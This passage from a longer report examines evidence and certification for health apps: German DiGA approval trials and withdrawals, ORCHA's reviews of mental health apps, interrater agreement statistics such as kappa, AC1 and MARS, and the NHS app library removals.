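sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, shows how long a withdrawal can take. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022. When the 24 months ended, the regulator concluded that the manufacturer had not shown a positive healthcare effect and removed the app. The manufacturer went to court, and an interim order provisionally restored the app to the directory.

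Insolvency proceedings against the manufacturer began in February 2025, while the case was still open. Insurers had to keep paying €690 per prescription. The app left the directory on 22 January 2026, after a decision by the higher social court of Schleswig-Holstein. Insurers may have a claim to more than €10 million in repayments, but GKV-Spitzenverband expects that most of it is lost.

GKV-Spitzenverband reports that BfArM found no proof of benefit in this case, but gives no figures for how many migraine days patients had with and without the app. KVN (2024), the association of statutory health insurance doctors in Lower Saxony, also gave no figures for Cankado, the breast cancer app whose server had exposed patients' records. It told its members only that the submitted studies "could not demonstrate a sufficient positive healthcare effect" (in translation).

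Doctors therefore cannot tell from these notices whether an app had no benefit or one too small for BfArM. According to Sippli and colleagues, BfArM does not publish its evaluations of the studies, and manufacturers must publish a study within 12 months of a permanent listing. A manufacturer whose app fails never gets a permanent listing, so it can apparently leave the results unpublished. This also matters for the apps that remain, because the published trials are then mostly the successful ones.

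### How good are the trials?

Sippli and colleagues reviewed 23 approval studies, which covered 21 of the 33 apps with a permanent listing in March 2024. The deadline for publishing had not yet passed for the other 12. The trials had between 56 and 1,245 participants, and all reported a statistically significant benefit. The table shows five of them.

| App and condition | Participants | Control group | Result | Dropout (app group, control group) |
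|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviva Direkt, obesity | 168 | Usual care | 2.9 kg more weight loss | 25%, 10% |
| Vivira, back pain | 215 | Standard physiotherapy | Pain score lower by 2.44 points | 9%, 6% |
| deprexis, depression (larger trial) | 1,013 | Usual care | Effect size 0.39 | 22%, 21% |
| Invirto, panic disorder | 84 | Usual care and supportive contact every four weeks | Effect size 0.50 | 43%, 8% |
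| NichtraucherHelden, smoking | 661 | Brief advice | 20.2% abstinent, against 10.5% | 54%, 32% |

Critics most often object to the control groups. In 21 of the 23 studies the control group received usual care, and in nearly all of them it was on a waiting list for the app. People on a waiting list know they haven't been given the app yet, so they may rate their symptoms as worse, or put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app later. People in the app group know they have the new treatment and may expect it to work.

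A trial can prevent this by blinding its participants, so that they don't know which group they are in. Blinding is difficult with an app, and few of the German trials did it. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 39 randomised trials, of which 29 were not blinded or did not mention blinding. Only six of the 39 had an active control group.

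The lack of blinding matters more because most of the trials asked patients to rate their own symptoms, and expectations can easily change those ratings. Sippli and colleagues therefore judged 21 of the 23 studies to be at high risk of bias in how they measured the outcome.

Dropout is the other main weakness. On average, 21.7% of participants in the app groups left before the end, compared with 11.8% in the control groups. If the people who left were the ones the app did not help, the results from those who stayed will make it look better than it is. In the smoking trial, more than half of the app group dropped out, so the apparent doubling in the number of people who quit smoking depends heavily on what one assumes about those who left. Sippli and colleagues rated 15 of the 23 studies at high risk of bias because of missing data.

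Zapp and colleagues found the same complaints across 16 publications, but those publications discuss many of the same trials, so they are not 16 independent confirmations.

Oviva Direkt accounted for 44% of all DiGA activations in 2025, or about 307,000. In its approval trial, the study team weighed the participants, which avoided the common weakness of relying on self-reports. But the trial had only 84 people in each group, and a quarter of the app group dropped out. The control group also got the app after three months, so the trial cannot show whether the app helps users keep weight off beyond that point.

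None of this shows that the apps don't work. A high risk of bias means that the true effect may be smaller than the reported one, but some of the reported effects are so large that the apps could still be useful if the true effects were much smaller. Usual care is also a reasonable comparison for some purposes. For a patient who faces months of waiting for a therapist, these trials provide evidence about whether things will go better with the app than without it. They provide much less evidence about whether the benefit comes from the app's content or whether any program that seemed attentive would do as well. One publication that Zapp and colleagues review proposes testing this with placebo apps.

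Vivira's trial comes closer to the comparison an insurer would want, because its control group received physiotherapy. The app group still reported less pain. However, participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own pain, so expectations may explain some of the difference.

### What manufacturers say about cost and delay

Manufacturers mainly complain that 12 months is too short. BVMed argues that the doctors and psychotherapists who serve as study centres are overloaded, and that some of BfArM's requirements are unclear or very high. It also says that what BfArM asks for in practice differs from the published guide, and it blames rising data protection requirements for higher development costs.

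The insurers' own figures support the complaint about time. Provisional listings have lasted 20 months on average, although the law normally allows only 12. The complaint about unwritten requirements is also plausible, because every permanently listed app came with a randomised trial even though the guide would accept a comparison based on existing data. Manufacturers may also have chosen the stronger design themselves because a rejection would have cost them more.

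The manufacturers' response to criticism of the trials themselves is weaker. When GKV-Spitzenverband discussed the evidence in an earlier report, SVDGV (2025) demanded that it delete the chapter, arguing that assessing evidence is BfArM's job and that the insurers had not examined the studies. That may be a fair point against the insurers, but Sippli and colleagues did examine the studies, so it does not answer their criticism.

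Insurers want to go further and abolish provisional listing. AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026) also calls for stricter proof of benefit and an end to free pricing in the first year. Insurers and app makers both have money at stake. Without provisional listing, only 14 of the 74 apps could have entered the directory when they did. The 34 that proved their benefit later would have had to fund a trial without income from insurers. Patients would have waited about 20 months longer for those apps, which might never have become available at all.

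In return, insurers would not have paid for the apps that failed. They cannot reclaim the €7.5 million or so they spent on withdrawn apps during those apps' first year of listing, which is less than 2% of the roughly €400 million they have spent on DiGA since 2020. Repayment claims of more than €25 million are also at risk because manufacturers may be unable to pay. High first-year prices have cost more than either, since insurers paid €56 million more than they would have at the average negotiated price. A price cap could reduce that cost without closing the provisional route.

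Better evidence may come from everyday use. Manufacturers have had to record how long and how often patients use their apps since 1 July 2026, Mittelstand Cafe reports, and the first figures are due by 15 April 2027. Insurers and manufacturers agree that this requirement is mostly bureaucracy. A group of associations lists the rules among the "superfluous requirements" that should be dropped (DeutschesApothekenPortal, 2026). Without a control group, the data cannot show that an app works, but they could show whether patients stop using it sooner than participants in its trial did. If so, that would be a good reason to doubt that the trial's result holds in practice.

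### The evidence behind 436 mental health apps

ORCHA records apps' evidence in its reviews but does not require it. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps* (Zych, Bond and colleagues, 2026) analysed its reviews of 436 mental health apps. ORCHA supplied the data and employs one of the authors. The paper appeared in May 2026, but ORCHA published the reviews between January 2021 and January 2022, so some apps may have gained evidence since.

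An app could have several kinds of evidence, so the rows in the table overlap.

| Evidence presented | Apps | Share of 436 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that users accept the app or benefit from it | 295 | 68% |
| None | 118 | 27% |
| Observational study | 59 | 14% |
| Randomised controlled trial | 32 | 7% |
| Systematic review or meta-analysis | 10 | 2% |

The most common kind of evidence is also the weakest. Users may like an app that does nothing for their depression.

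The overall share may be too harsh a measure, because a simple mood diary arguably doesn't need a randomised trial. ORCHA sorts apps by what they do, using tiers developed by NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the NHS. The top tier includes apps that help to treat, manage or diagnose a condition. Even in that tier, only 14 of 102 apps had a randomised trial, and 21 had no evidence at all. Of the 22 apps that were medical devices, five had a trial and eight had no evidence, which confirms that device status is a poor guide to whether an app works.

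The results that did exist were suspiciously good. Reviewers found a p-value, the usual test of whether a result could be due to chance, for 65 apps, and 63 were statistically significant. This is probably because developers show reviewers only the studies that worked, or because unsuccessful studies never get published. The German approval studies are suspicious for the same reason, since all 23 had significant results.

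The figures for trials cover all 436 apps that ORCHA assessed, including many that did not pass. ORCHA and the NHS set 65 out of 100 as the threshold for recommending an app to the public, and the median app scored 60. The overall score is also a poor signal of evidence because it combines three areas, so a pleasant design can partly make up for weak evidence. The median was 75 for user experience but only 46 for professional and clinical assurance.

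### What strict entry bought and what it cost

The two approaches identified about the same number of mental health apps with trials. ORCHA's reviewers found 32 among the 436, and the German directory listed 32 apps for mental illness at the end of 2025, a few of them still provisional. Apps with trials are easier to find in the German directory, because doctors can rely on every permanently listed app to have a randomised trial behind it. Someone browsing the apps that ORCHA reviewed would have to pick out the one in 14 with a trial.

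Not all of those trials were run because of the strict rule. The earliest approval study began in 2012, seven years before Germany passed the law, so some apps in the directory already had evidence. Whether the rule prompted a trial makes no difference to a doctor choosing an app.

The German directory's evidence requirement limits how many apps it covers. According to the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, more than 200 manufacturers had applied by December 2024. The directory listed 56 apps at that time, while ORCHA's dataset, which covers about one year of published reviews, contains 2,127. At the end of 2025, more than half of the German apps were for mental illness, one was for heart and circulatory diseases, and one was for digestive diseases. A patient who wants an app for high blood pressure gets almost no help from the directory and will probably turn to an app store.

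Some of that loss is intended, because insurers should not pay for an app without evidence. But some of it falls on apps that would have passed if their makers could have afforded a trial, and nobody knows how many. Provisional listing was meant to reduce this loss, and it seems to have done so, since 34 apps went on to prove a benefit.

But provisional listing also weakens the badge. A third of the provisional apps whose outcome is known (17 of 51, counting sinCephalea) have left the directory without proof that they worked. Patients may not realise that an app is only provisionally listed, because insurers pay for provisional and permanent apps alike. GKV-Spitzenverband reports that some manufacturers already advertise provisionally listed apps with "clinically confirmed efficacy".

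## Do different assessors reach the same verdict on the same app?

Assessors often disagree about the same app. Two people who trained together on the same scale usually give similar scores. But six untrained reviewers agreed well on only one of 22 measures, and three public rating platforms agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. The ISO label did better in a trial across five countries, although nobody calculated the letter grades that users would see.

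Poor agreement between assessors undermines a badge even if every assessor is honest and careful. A developer that fails with one assessor could pass with another, and when a patient compares two badged apps, the differences in their assessments may come from the assessors rather than the apps.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of questions to which two assessors give the same answer. But two assessors who say "yes" to almost everything will agree most of the time even if they ignore the app. Researchers therefore correct for chance by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the chance agreement. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less than chance.

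Chance agreement is difficult to estimate. Suppose two assessors answer 100 yes/no questions about an app. They both say yes to 90 and disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five of those. Each has then said yes 95 times and no five times. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives the formulas for two common statistics, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, and the table applies them to this example.

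| Step | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905 | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 |
| Corrected agreement | (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05 | (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.89 |

The same answers show no agreement beyond chance on kappa but excellent agreement on AC1, because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa's estimate is the rate at which two people would agree if each said yes at random 95% of the time. That rate is 90.5%, slightly higher than the assessors' 90%. AC1 assumes that assessors guess only when they are unsure how to classify something. Its estimate of chance agreement is highest when yes and no are equally common, and it shrinks as the answers become one-sided.

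Kappa can be misleadingly low when assessors agree on most cases but the condition is rare, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. In one case that Wongpakaran and colleagues report, two interviewers assessed 19 psychiatric patients for antisocial personality disorder and agreed on 17 of them. Because the disorder was rare in the group, kappa was only 0.44, while AC1 was 0.87. The paradox is real, but the paper's recommendation of AC1 is not independent, since Gwet, who developed AC1, is one of its authors.

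AC1 has the opposite problem, because it can be high even when assessors agree only by chance. Two assessors who answered yes at random to 95% of the questions would get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of almost 0.90. In the worked example, each assessor says no five times, but never to the same question as the other. This is the lowest agreement possible with five "no" answers each, and AC1 is still 0.89.

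Kappa is the better guide for certification in this example because each "no" marks a possible fault in the app. The two assessors did not agree on a single "no", so a developer would get two lists of things to fix with no items in common.

The choice of statistic matters much less when the answers are mixed. If the assessors had agreed on yes for 45 questions and on no for 45, and had disagreed on the other ten, with each saying yes to five, raw agreement would again be 90% but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.80. But one-sided answers are likely in app certification, because developers who apply have usually prepared for the questions.

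Researchers also label ranges of these scores with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", which are less informative than the scores themselves. The best-known labels come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

### Six reviewers without training

*Interrater Reliability of mHealth App Rating Measures* (Powell, 2016) tested how well app reviewers agree when they have only written definitions to guide them. The apps were the top ten search results for "depression" and the top ten for "smoking" in the US iTunes App Store in March 2015. Six reviewers, all co-authors of the study, rated them on 22 measures taken from PsyberGuide, the Anxiety and Depression Association of America and published research. The reviewers included clinicians, technology experts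 and researchers, and they did not discuss their ratings.

Powell measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but works with any number of reviewers and with missing ratings. Powell counted a score above 0.667 as agreement, and only one of the 22 measures scored that high across all 20 apps. The table shows eight of the measures.

| Measure | All 20 apps | Depression apps | Smoking apps |
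|---|---|---|---|
| Interactiveness and feedback | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Password protection | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Number of consumer ratings | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Explicit privacy policy | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Encryption | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Ease of use | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Errors and performance issues | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Reviewers tended to agree most on measures that required little judgement, and they agreed poorly on the qualities that matter most to a patient, such as whether the app seems likely to work. But there were exceptions. Interactiveness, the only measure that passed, is a matter of opinion. Powell suggests that reviewers can judge it from a general impression of the app, whereas a reviewer in a hurry can easily miss a single feature such as a privacy policy.

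Agreement on the number of consumer ratings was surprisingly low, with an alpha of just 0.59, even though reviewers only had to sort a figure from the app store into one of three ranges. The reviews took place over three months, so the figure may have changed between reviews. One reviewer also assessed the wrong app twice, and Powell excluded those ratings.

Better reviewers could not have prevented some of the other disagreements. Several of the smoking apps had a password for their social network but not for the rest of the app, so the question about password protection needed to be better written because both "yes" and "no" were defensible answers. Reviewers also used their own iPhones, probably with different models and system versions, so an app may have crashed for one person and run smoothly for another. If so, both answers would be correct, and a certifier would need to specify the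 test device.

Powell chose reviewers who had no training and spent only several minutes on each app, to imitate someone who reads the definitions and starts rating. The results are therefore a reason for caution about checklists that anyone can pick up, but weak evidence about a certifier with experienced staff. At ORCHA, according to Zych and colleagues, new reviewers train for around six months before they review apps live. Two reviewers assess each app, and a third joins only if they disagree. That probably makes the final scores more consistent, but it also means that readers can't tell from the published scores how often the first two reviewers disagreed.

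### What happens when raters train together

Among widely used scales, the Mobile App Rating Scale (MARS) has the best record for agreement between assessors. Stoyanov, Hides and colleagues built it from criteria in 25 earlier publications (*Mobile App Rating Scale*, 2015). It has 23 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, with a written description of what each score means. Nineteen cover engagement, functionality, aesthetics and information. The other four record the rater's own opinion and do not count towards the main score.

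Two expert raters first tried the scale on ten mental health apps, one of which was faulty and was excluded. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.57 on the other nine. The ICC suits numerical scores because it treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. The raters then discussed the differences in their scores and changed some of the wording. For example, they had been unsure whether missing information should count as a flaw or make a question "not applicable". When they independently rated 50 more apps, the ICC rose to 0.79.

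That figure describes the average of the two raters' scores, which is steadier than either rater's score alone. The figure for a single rater works out at about 0.65, which matters when a library has only one person review each app. Agreement also varied between parts of the scale, with an ICC of 0.80 for engagement but only 0.50 for functionality. Functionality includes ease of use, which had also caused trouble for Powell's reviewers.

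The result also held for other raters. *Validation of the Mobile Application Rating Scale (MARS)* (Terhorst, Philippi et al., 2020) pooled data from 15 international reviews and found an ICC of 0.82 for 793 apps, each rated by two people. The ICCs for the scale's four parts ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, so agreement on functionality was no longer weak.

The calculation seems to have compared each reviewer's 15,067 individual answers instead of their overall scores for the 793 apps. Part of the agreement may therefore come from raters scoring some questions higher than others in the same way. Stoyanov's raters, for instance, gave an average of 4.0 for navigation and 2.3 for customization. Two people who both score navigation higher than customization will seem to agree even if they cannot tell a good app from a bad one. But averaging 19 answers per app cancels out some random errors, so agreement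 on the overall score could be higher or lower than 0.82.

The way teams use the scale may also raise the agreement figures. In *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development*, four reviewers completed a training course and practised on three apps. Whenever the ICC for an app fell below 0.75, they discussed their ratings until they reached a consensus. This is a sensible way to produce a rating, but if any of the pooled data came from ratings that a team had already discussed, the figures would overstate how well reviewers agree independently.

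Without training, agreement on the same scale was much worse. *Assessing the Quality of Mobile Health-Related Apps* (Miró and Llorens-Vernet, 2021) tested MARS with eight people who had no training in it: two clinical researchers, two engineers, two health care professionals and two potential patients. The eight rated four popular apps for chronic conditions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29 for the whole scale and 0.06 for the questions on information. A newer guide of 48 yes/no questions reached 0.45.

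Training probably explains much of the difference, but other factors may also have contributed. The study covered only four apps, all among the most downloaded, and if they were similar in quality, there were few differences for reviewers to agree on. The reviewers also came from very different backgrounds, whereas Stoyanov's two raters both had psychology degrees and experience with software.

Assessors' backgrounds may matter particularly for technical questions. On the newer guide's security questions, the two engineers had an alpha of 0.78, the two health care professionals 0.76, and the two clinical researchers only 0.18. This is weak evidence for leaving security to engineers, because the health care professionals agreed almost as closely, and with two people in each group, a single careless reviewer could account for the gap between the engineers and the researchers.

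MARS studies mostly measure agreement between raters on the same team. Stoyanov and colleagues advise raters to settle what ambiguous questions mean and to practise until they agree. Two teams could each follow this advice and reach high agreement, yet interpret the questions differently. Researchers therefore have to compare organizations to find out whether their badges mean the same thing.

### Three platforms and the most popular apps

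In *By the numbers*, Carlo, Hosseini Ghomi and colleagues (2019) compared how three public platforms, ORCHA, PsyberGuide and MindTools.io, rated the 25 most downloaded mental and behavioural health apps. All three platforms had expert reviewers, but they used different questions and scales. The researchers grouped the ratings under three headings and sorted each rating into a top, middle or bottom band.

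They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was 0.228 for credibility and evidence, 0.147 for data use and security, and 0.13 for user experience. The paper's text gives the range as 0.147 to 0.228, which omits the user experience figure. Even the highest value is far below the agreement among Stoyanov's raters, although kappa and the ICC are not directly comparable.

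Peak, a brain training app with 42 million downloads, was the most popular in the study. Its ratings show what a kappa this low can mean for someone choosing an app.

| Heading | MindTools.io | PsyberGuide | ORCHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| User experience | 3.2 out of 5 (middle) | 4.52 out of 5 (top) | 26 out of 30 (top) |
| Credibility and evidence | "Very good" (top) | 2.86 out of 5 (middle) | 28 out of 40 (top) |
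| Data use and security | "Transparent" (top) | "Unacceptable" (bottom) | 23.5 out of 30 (top) |

Someone worried about privacy would have been reassured by MindTools.io or ORCHA but would have avoided the app after reading PsyberGuide. The ratings alone don't show which review was right, because Carlo and colleagues compared published reviews and did not test the app.

The platforms rated slightly different things. ORCHA rated "data security," PsyberGuide rated "transparency," and MindTools.io rated "privacy explanation." An app could have secure servers and a poor privacy policy, so ORCHA and PsyberGuide could disagree about it and both be right. Differing categories are a weaker explanation for disagreements between PsyberGuide and MindTools.io, because both rated how openly a company explains what it does with data.

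Some of the disagreement may also be due to the age of the reviews. ORCHA's reviews of the 25 apps were 109 days old on average and those on MindTools.io were 714 days old, so the platforms may have assessed different versions of an app or its privacy policy. A user who read both reviews on the same day would still get contradictory advice.

Peak was the only one of the ten most downloaded apps that two platforms placed in opposite bands under the same heading. All three platforms put Headspace, a meditation app, in the top band for credibility and the middle band for data practices. Disagreements were more typically between neighbouring bands, and these matter less unless the boundary is also a pass mark.

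The way the researchers made the bands also affects the kappas. They used MindTools.io's interpretation key and ORCHA's own green, yellow and red ranges. PsyberGuide had no such guide for its numerical scores, so they divided those based on their distribution. The bands are therefore not true thirds, and an app could land in different bands only because one platform was stricter with its colours. For user experience, 35 of the 54 ratings were in the top band, and such one-sided ratings lower kappa, as in the worked example. The user experience kappa of 0.13 may therefore understate how much the platforms agreed.

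The figure for data use is harder to explain away. Half of those ratings were in the middle band and about a quarter were in each of the others, so the ratings varied enough for the platforms to agree on which apps were better or worse, but they mostly did not.

### Users and professionals

Professional reviewers can also agree with each other but disagree with the apps' users. Hudson, Negbenose and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Professional and Consumer Ratings of Mental Health Apps*, recruited 21 people in the UK who had experienced mental health problems. Each tried three of 11 apps over three days, then answered open questions on six topics, such as ease of use, appearance and whether their data felt secure. The researchers coded each answer as positive or negative and compared it with the ratings of PsyberGuide's trained reviewers.

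Users and professionals disagreed on 198 of 372 ratings, or 53%. In 149 of these cases the user was positive and the professional negative, and in the other 49 the reverse was true. Cohen's kappa calculated from these numbers is 0.00, so the two groups agreed no more often than chance would predict.

The headline figure is less alarming than it looks because the researchers counted every professional score at or below the median as negative. This made at least half of the scores on each topic negative, however good the apps were. On a topic where most apps scored 4 out of 5, a 4 would have counted as negative. The method explains why professionals appear harsher than users in this comparison, even though they gave the apps an average of about 4.6 stars out of five and users gave them 3.6.

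The star ratings avoid this problem, but users and professionals still agreed little on them, with a weighted kappa of 0.11. Weighted kappa, like the ICC, counts near misses as partial agreement. On whether they would recommend the app, the figure was 0.05. Two professionals agreed more with each other, at 0.57 on stars and 0.67 on recommendations. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked about half of the apps for their high credibility scores on PsyberGuide, which probably raised the professionals' ratings and left less variation for raters to agree on.

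Users and professionals also had different priorities. One of the users' most common complaints was cost, especially when free versions kept most features behind a paywall. They valued tracking their mood and learning about mental health, which Hudson and colleagues think professional reviewers overlook. The low agreement means that an expert's recommendation is a poor predictor of whether a particular patient will like the app, but it could reflect these different priorities rather than bad rating by either group.

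### Testing the ISO label in five countries

The ISO label depends on agreement between assessors more than any other scheme does, because its designers want organizations in many countries to issue the same label. In a trial of 24 apps, Frey and colleagues tested whether assessors agreed. Two of five assessment organizations independently examined each app and its developer's documents. The five organizations were in the UK, Italy, Spain, Canada and France. Three were private companies, and two were health authorities that each used a subcontractor.

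Twelve of the review's 81 questions only collect background information. The researchers calculated AC1 for the remaining 69, which assessors answer with "yes", "no" or, in some cases, "not applicable". The trial ran in three rounds between November 2022 and April 2024, and the team revised the assessors' handbook after each.

| Round | Apps | Poor (below 0.20) | Fair (0.21–0.40) | Moderate (0.41–0.60) | Good (above 0.60) | Median AC1 |
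|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 22 questions | 3 | 20 | 24 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 questions | 3 | 18 | 43 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 questions | 10 | 14 | 41 | 0.67 |

In the last round, 55 of the 69 questions (80%) had an AC1 above 0.41. This is much better agreement than the three rating platforms achieved, even though the assessors were organizations in different countries working on long, technical documents. Assessors evidently agree more when they use the same questions and the same evidence.

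But agreement stopped improving after round 2. In that round, 61 questions met the same standard, six more than in round 3. Frey and colleagues describe agreement as relatively stable between the two rounds, which is true of the median. As possible explanations, they suggest that the handbook had become stricter and that the last round included a larger share of medical devices, which are more complex. The drop could also be noise, because each question had few pairs of answers. There were at most three in round 1 and at most 13 in round 3, when the researchers lost one organization's answers for one app because of a technical problem.

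#### Which questions caused trouble

Frey and colleagues report results by section and do not name the four questions with poor agreement in the last round. Between rounds 2 and 3, agreement fell on "Healthy and safe", which covers health risks and benefits, and on "Easy to use". It held steady on "Secure data" and stayed level or improved on "Robust build".

The assessors' ratings of the handbook suggest that "Easy to use" is the harder problem to fix. They rated the clarity of its instructions from 0 (very unclear) to 2 (completely clear). Between the first and last rounds, the median rose from 1.54 to 1.88 for "Healthy and safe" and from 1.21 to 1.92 for "Robust build", but for "Easy to use" it was 1.54 in both rounds. Ease of use was also among the weakest measures in Powell's study and part of the weakest section in the original MARS test. Whether an app is easy to use depends on who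 is using it, so clearer instructions may have only a limited effect.

After each round, the assessors met to discuss their disagreements and settled on a final answer to each question. The team used these discussions, the agreement figures and interviews with developers to revise the handbook. The revised version lists the documents the developer must provide, the smaller requirements the assessor must check, and which of those requirements an app must meet to earn a "yes". This addresses a common source of disagreement, where two people see the same document but disagree about what is good enough.

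The team is also considering giving new assessors practice assessments and using software to check some requirements automatically, such as where an app sends data. Automatic checks would make the answers more consistent and could catch the kind of fault that reviewers missed in the first NHS library.

#### How much the 80% is worth

An AC1 of 0.41 is a modest standard. For a yes/no question with an even mix of answers, it means that two organizations gave the same answer for about 70% of apps. A developer would therefore have about a 30% chance of getting a different answer from another assessor.

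Some questions are also almost certain to meet this standard. If at least 80% of the answers to a yes/no question are "yes", AC1 cannot fall below 0.41, even if the organizations disagree about every app that got a "no". The published results do not show how many answers were "yes", so it is unclear how many of the 55 questions passed for this reason. Reporting kappa alongside AC1, as Wongpakaran and colleagues suggest, would have helped.

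The words "moderate" and "good" are similarly problematic because they come from a scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa and AC1 values cannot be compared and that Landis and Koch's labels for kappa are inappropriate for AC1. The same objection applies to the very similar labels Frey and colleagues used.

The trial did not compare verdicts. The handbook was still a draft, so nobody calculated letter grades. Disagreements on single questions might cancel out, so that two organizations give an app the same grade for different reasons, or they might fall on questions that decide the grade. The trial therefore cannot show how often another assessor would have given a C to an app labeled B, which a patient relying on the label needs to know.

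Sixteen of the 18 authors worked for organizations that assess digital health products, and all of them were involved in the EU project to introduce the label. They had an interest in showing that assessors agree. But they acknowledged the trial's limits and called for larger studies with the final handbook. They also cited simpler tools with better results, including the American Psychiatric Association's framework, where 79% of questions had a kappa above 0.60.

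Their explanation is that those tools ask simpler questions and use only public information, so reviewers have less to disagree about. This is plausible, and it suggests a trade-off between agreement and depth. Reviewers will agree more often on whether a privacy policy exists than on whether it is adequate. Frey and colleagues cite an interview study reporting that even notified bodies interpret the EU's device rules differently.

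Assessors in the trial also could not contact developers, so both organizations worked from the same documents. In real assessments they will be able to ask for more, which should clear up some misunderstandings. But two organizations may ask for different things and then judge the same app on different evidence.

### When assessors agree and are wrong

If two assessors give different answers to a factual question about the same version of an app, at least one of them is wrong. Low agreement is therefore good evidence of a problem. High agreement is only weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, because assessors may give the same wrong answer.

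Any two people checking the paperwork for the first NHS app library would have agreed to list the same insecure apps, so the scheme could have had perfect interrater reliability and the same security faults.

In Powell's study, the reviewers agreed perfectly on whether the ten smoking apps used encryption. But they looked only at the apps and their store pages, which would not show whether an app encrypts its traffic, so they can only have agreed on what the makers did or did not disclose. Powell notes that the study did not address whether the measures were valid.

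MARS has a similar gap on evidence. One of its questions is whether anyone has tested the app in a published scientific study. Terhorst and colleagues found no such evidence for 1,230 of their 1,299 apps (95%). Raters mark the question "not applicable" for these apps, and the score is an average of the applicable questions, so an app loses no points for being untested. Two raters can agree closely that such an app deserves four out of five, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the app works.

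*Popular Evidence-Based Commercial Mental Health Apps* (Lau, 2021) shows that assessors can agree closely on scores that barely reflect an app's evidence-based content. Two raters scored 19 mental health apps with MARS and agreed almost perfectly (an ICC of 0.97), but their scores had almost no relationship with the number of evidence-based techniques in each app (a correlation of 0.09). Headspace had the highest score and used a single technique. Counting techniques is not a strong test of the scores' validity, however, because an app that teaches one technique well may help more than an app that teaches five badly.

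MARS scores do seem to reflect whether an app is pleasant and works smoothly, at least for these 19 apps. App store ratings in the same study correlated with the scores for functionality (0.74) and aesthetics (0.70). Studies of other apps have found weaker links with star ratings or none.

Developers of rating scales often test validity by comparing one scale with another. Terhorst and colleagues did this for 120 apps and found a correlation of 0.91 between MARS and Enlight, another expert rating scale. This is reassuring evidence that MARS measures what experts think of an app, but it cannot show that highly rated apps make people healthier, because both scales could miss the same things. Terhorst and colleagues leave testing the predictive validity of MARS to future studies.

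Zych and colleagues found that mental health apps that collected more data tended to get higher ORCHA scores. One possible reason is that apps with more features need more data and also do better on other questions. But a user who cares about privacy might expect these apps to score lower, and even full agreement between ORCHA's reviewers would not settle whether they deserve higher scores.

Some researchers check their raters against a reference answer as well as against each other. In *Evaluating the quality, safety, and functionality of commonly used smartphone apps*, a study of apps for people with bipolar disorder, each rater first had to assess two practice apps and reach a kappa above 0.75 with answers prepared by experts. This prevents a team from developing its own interpretation of the questions, although the experts could be mistaken too. Expert opinion may be the best reference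 available for judging whether an app is engaging, but an assessor can record the app's traffic to see whether it encrypts a password.

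## What happened to a certificate when the app changed or failed?

The NHS removed apps from its libraries for different reasons and rarely gave the reason for a particular removal. Outsiders found the worst faults. The library's own checks caught other problems, but only after the law changed. The NHS also removed some apps because its policy had changed. None of the accounts mentions anyone notifying people who had already installed a removed app.

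Most of these accounts don't give the date when the library first listed an app, so several durations in the table are limits based on each library's opening date.

| Removal | Who found the problem | Time in the library | What users learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvetch and Doctoralia, July 2015 | medConfidential, a campaign group | Unknown, but at least six weeks after its complaint | No notice on record |
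| Apps with the worst leaks, by September 2015 | Researchers at Imperial College London | Probably 16 to 30 months | That some apps had gone, but not which |
| The whole first library, October 2015 | Nobody; NHS England ended the pilot | Up to 31 months | A notice on the library's website |
| Babylon and Now GP, March 2018 | Nobody; NHS England changed its policy | About 11 months for Babylon, unknown for Now GP | No notice on record |
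| Ten apps including Couch to 5K, around March 2019 | The library's own assessors | Up to about two years | No notice on record before an annual report in July 2019 |
| The whole second library, December 2021 | Nobody; the NHS changed its approach | Up to 56 months | A notice on the NHS website |

### Removals from the first library

An assessor could have seen the problems with Kvetch and Doctoralia by opening the apps. Kvetch's makers presented it as an experiment to "make sickness social". It had an alcoholism group that the whole community could see, and it encouraged people to "check your friends in for a laugh". Doctoralia, a Spanish service for finding doctors, listed at least one GP who had died. These details come from *There's an app for that?*, an October 2015 press release by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential. The campaigners were hostile to the library, but their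 complaints were specific enough to check.

The group had sent those complaints through the library's own feedback forms. Six weeks later it had received no reply and nothing had changed, according to Computing's *NHS Choices and now Apps*. NHS England removed the two apps after Computing had spoken to the group, which suggests that press interest mattered more than the complaints. The apps may have stayed in the library even longer, because The Conversation reports that medConfidential found substandard apps there in 2014, although it doesn't name them.

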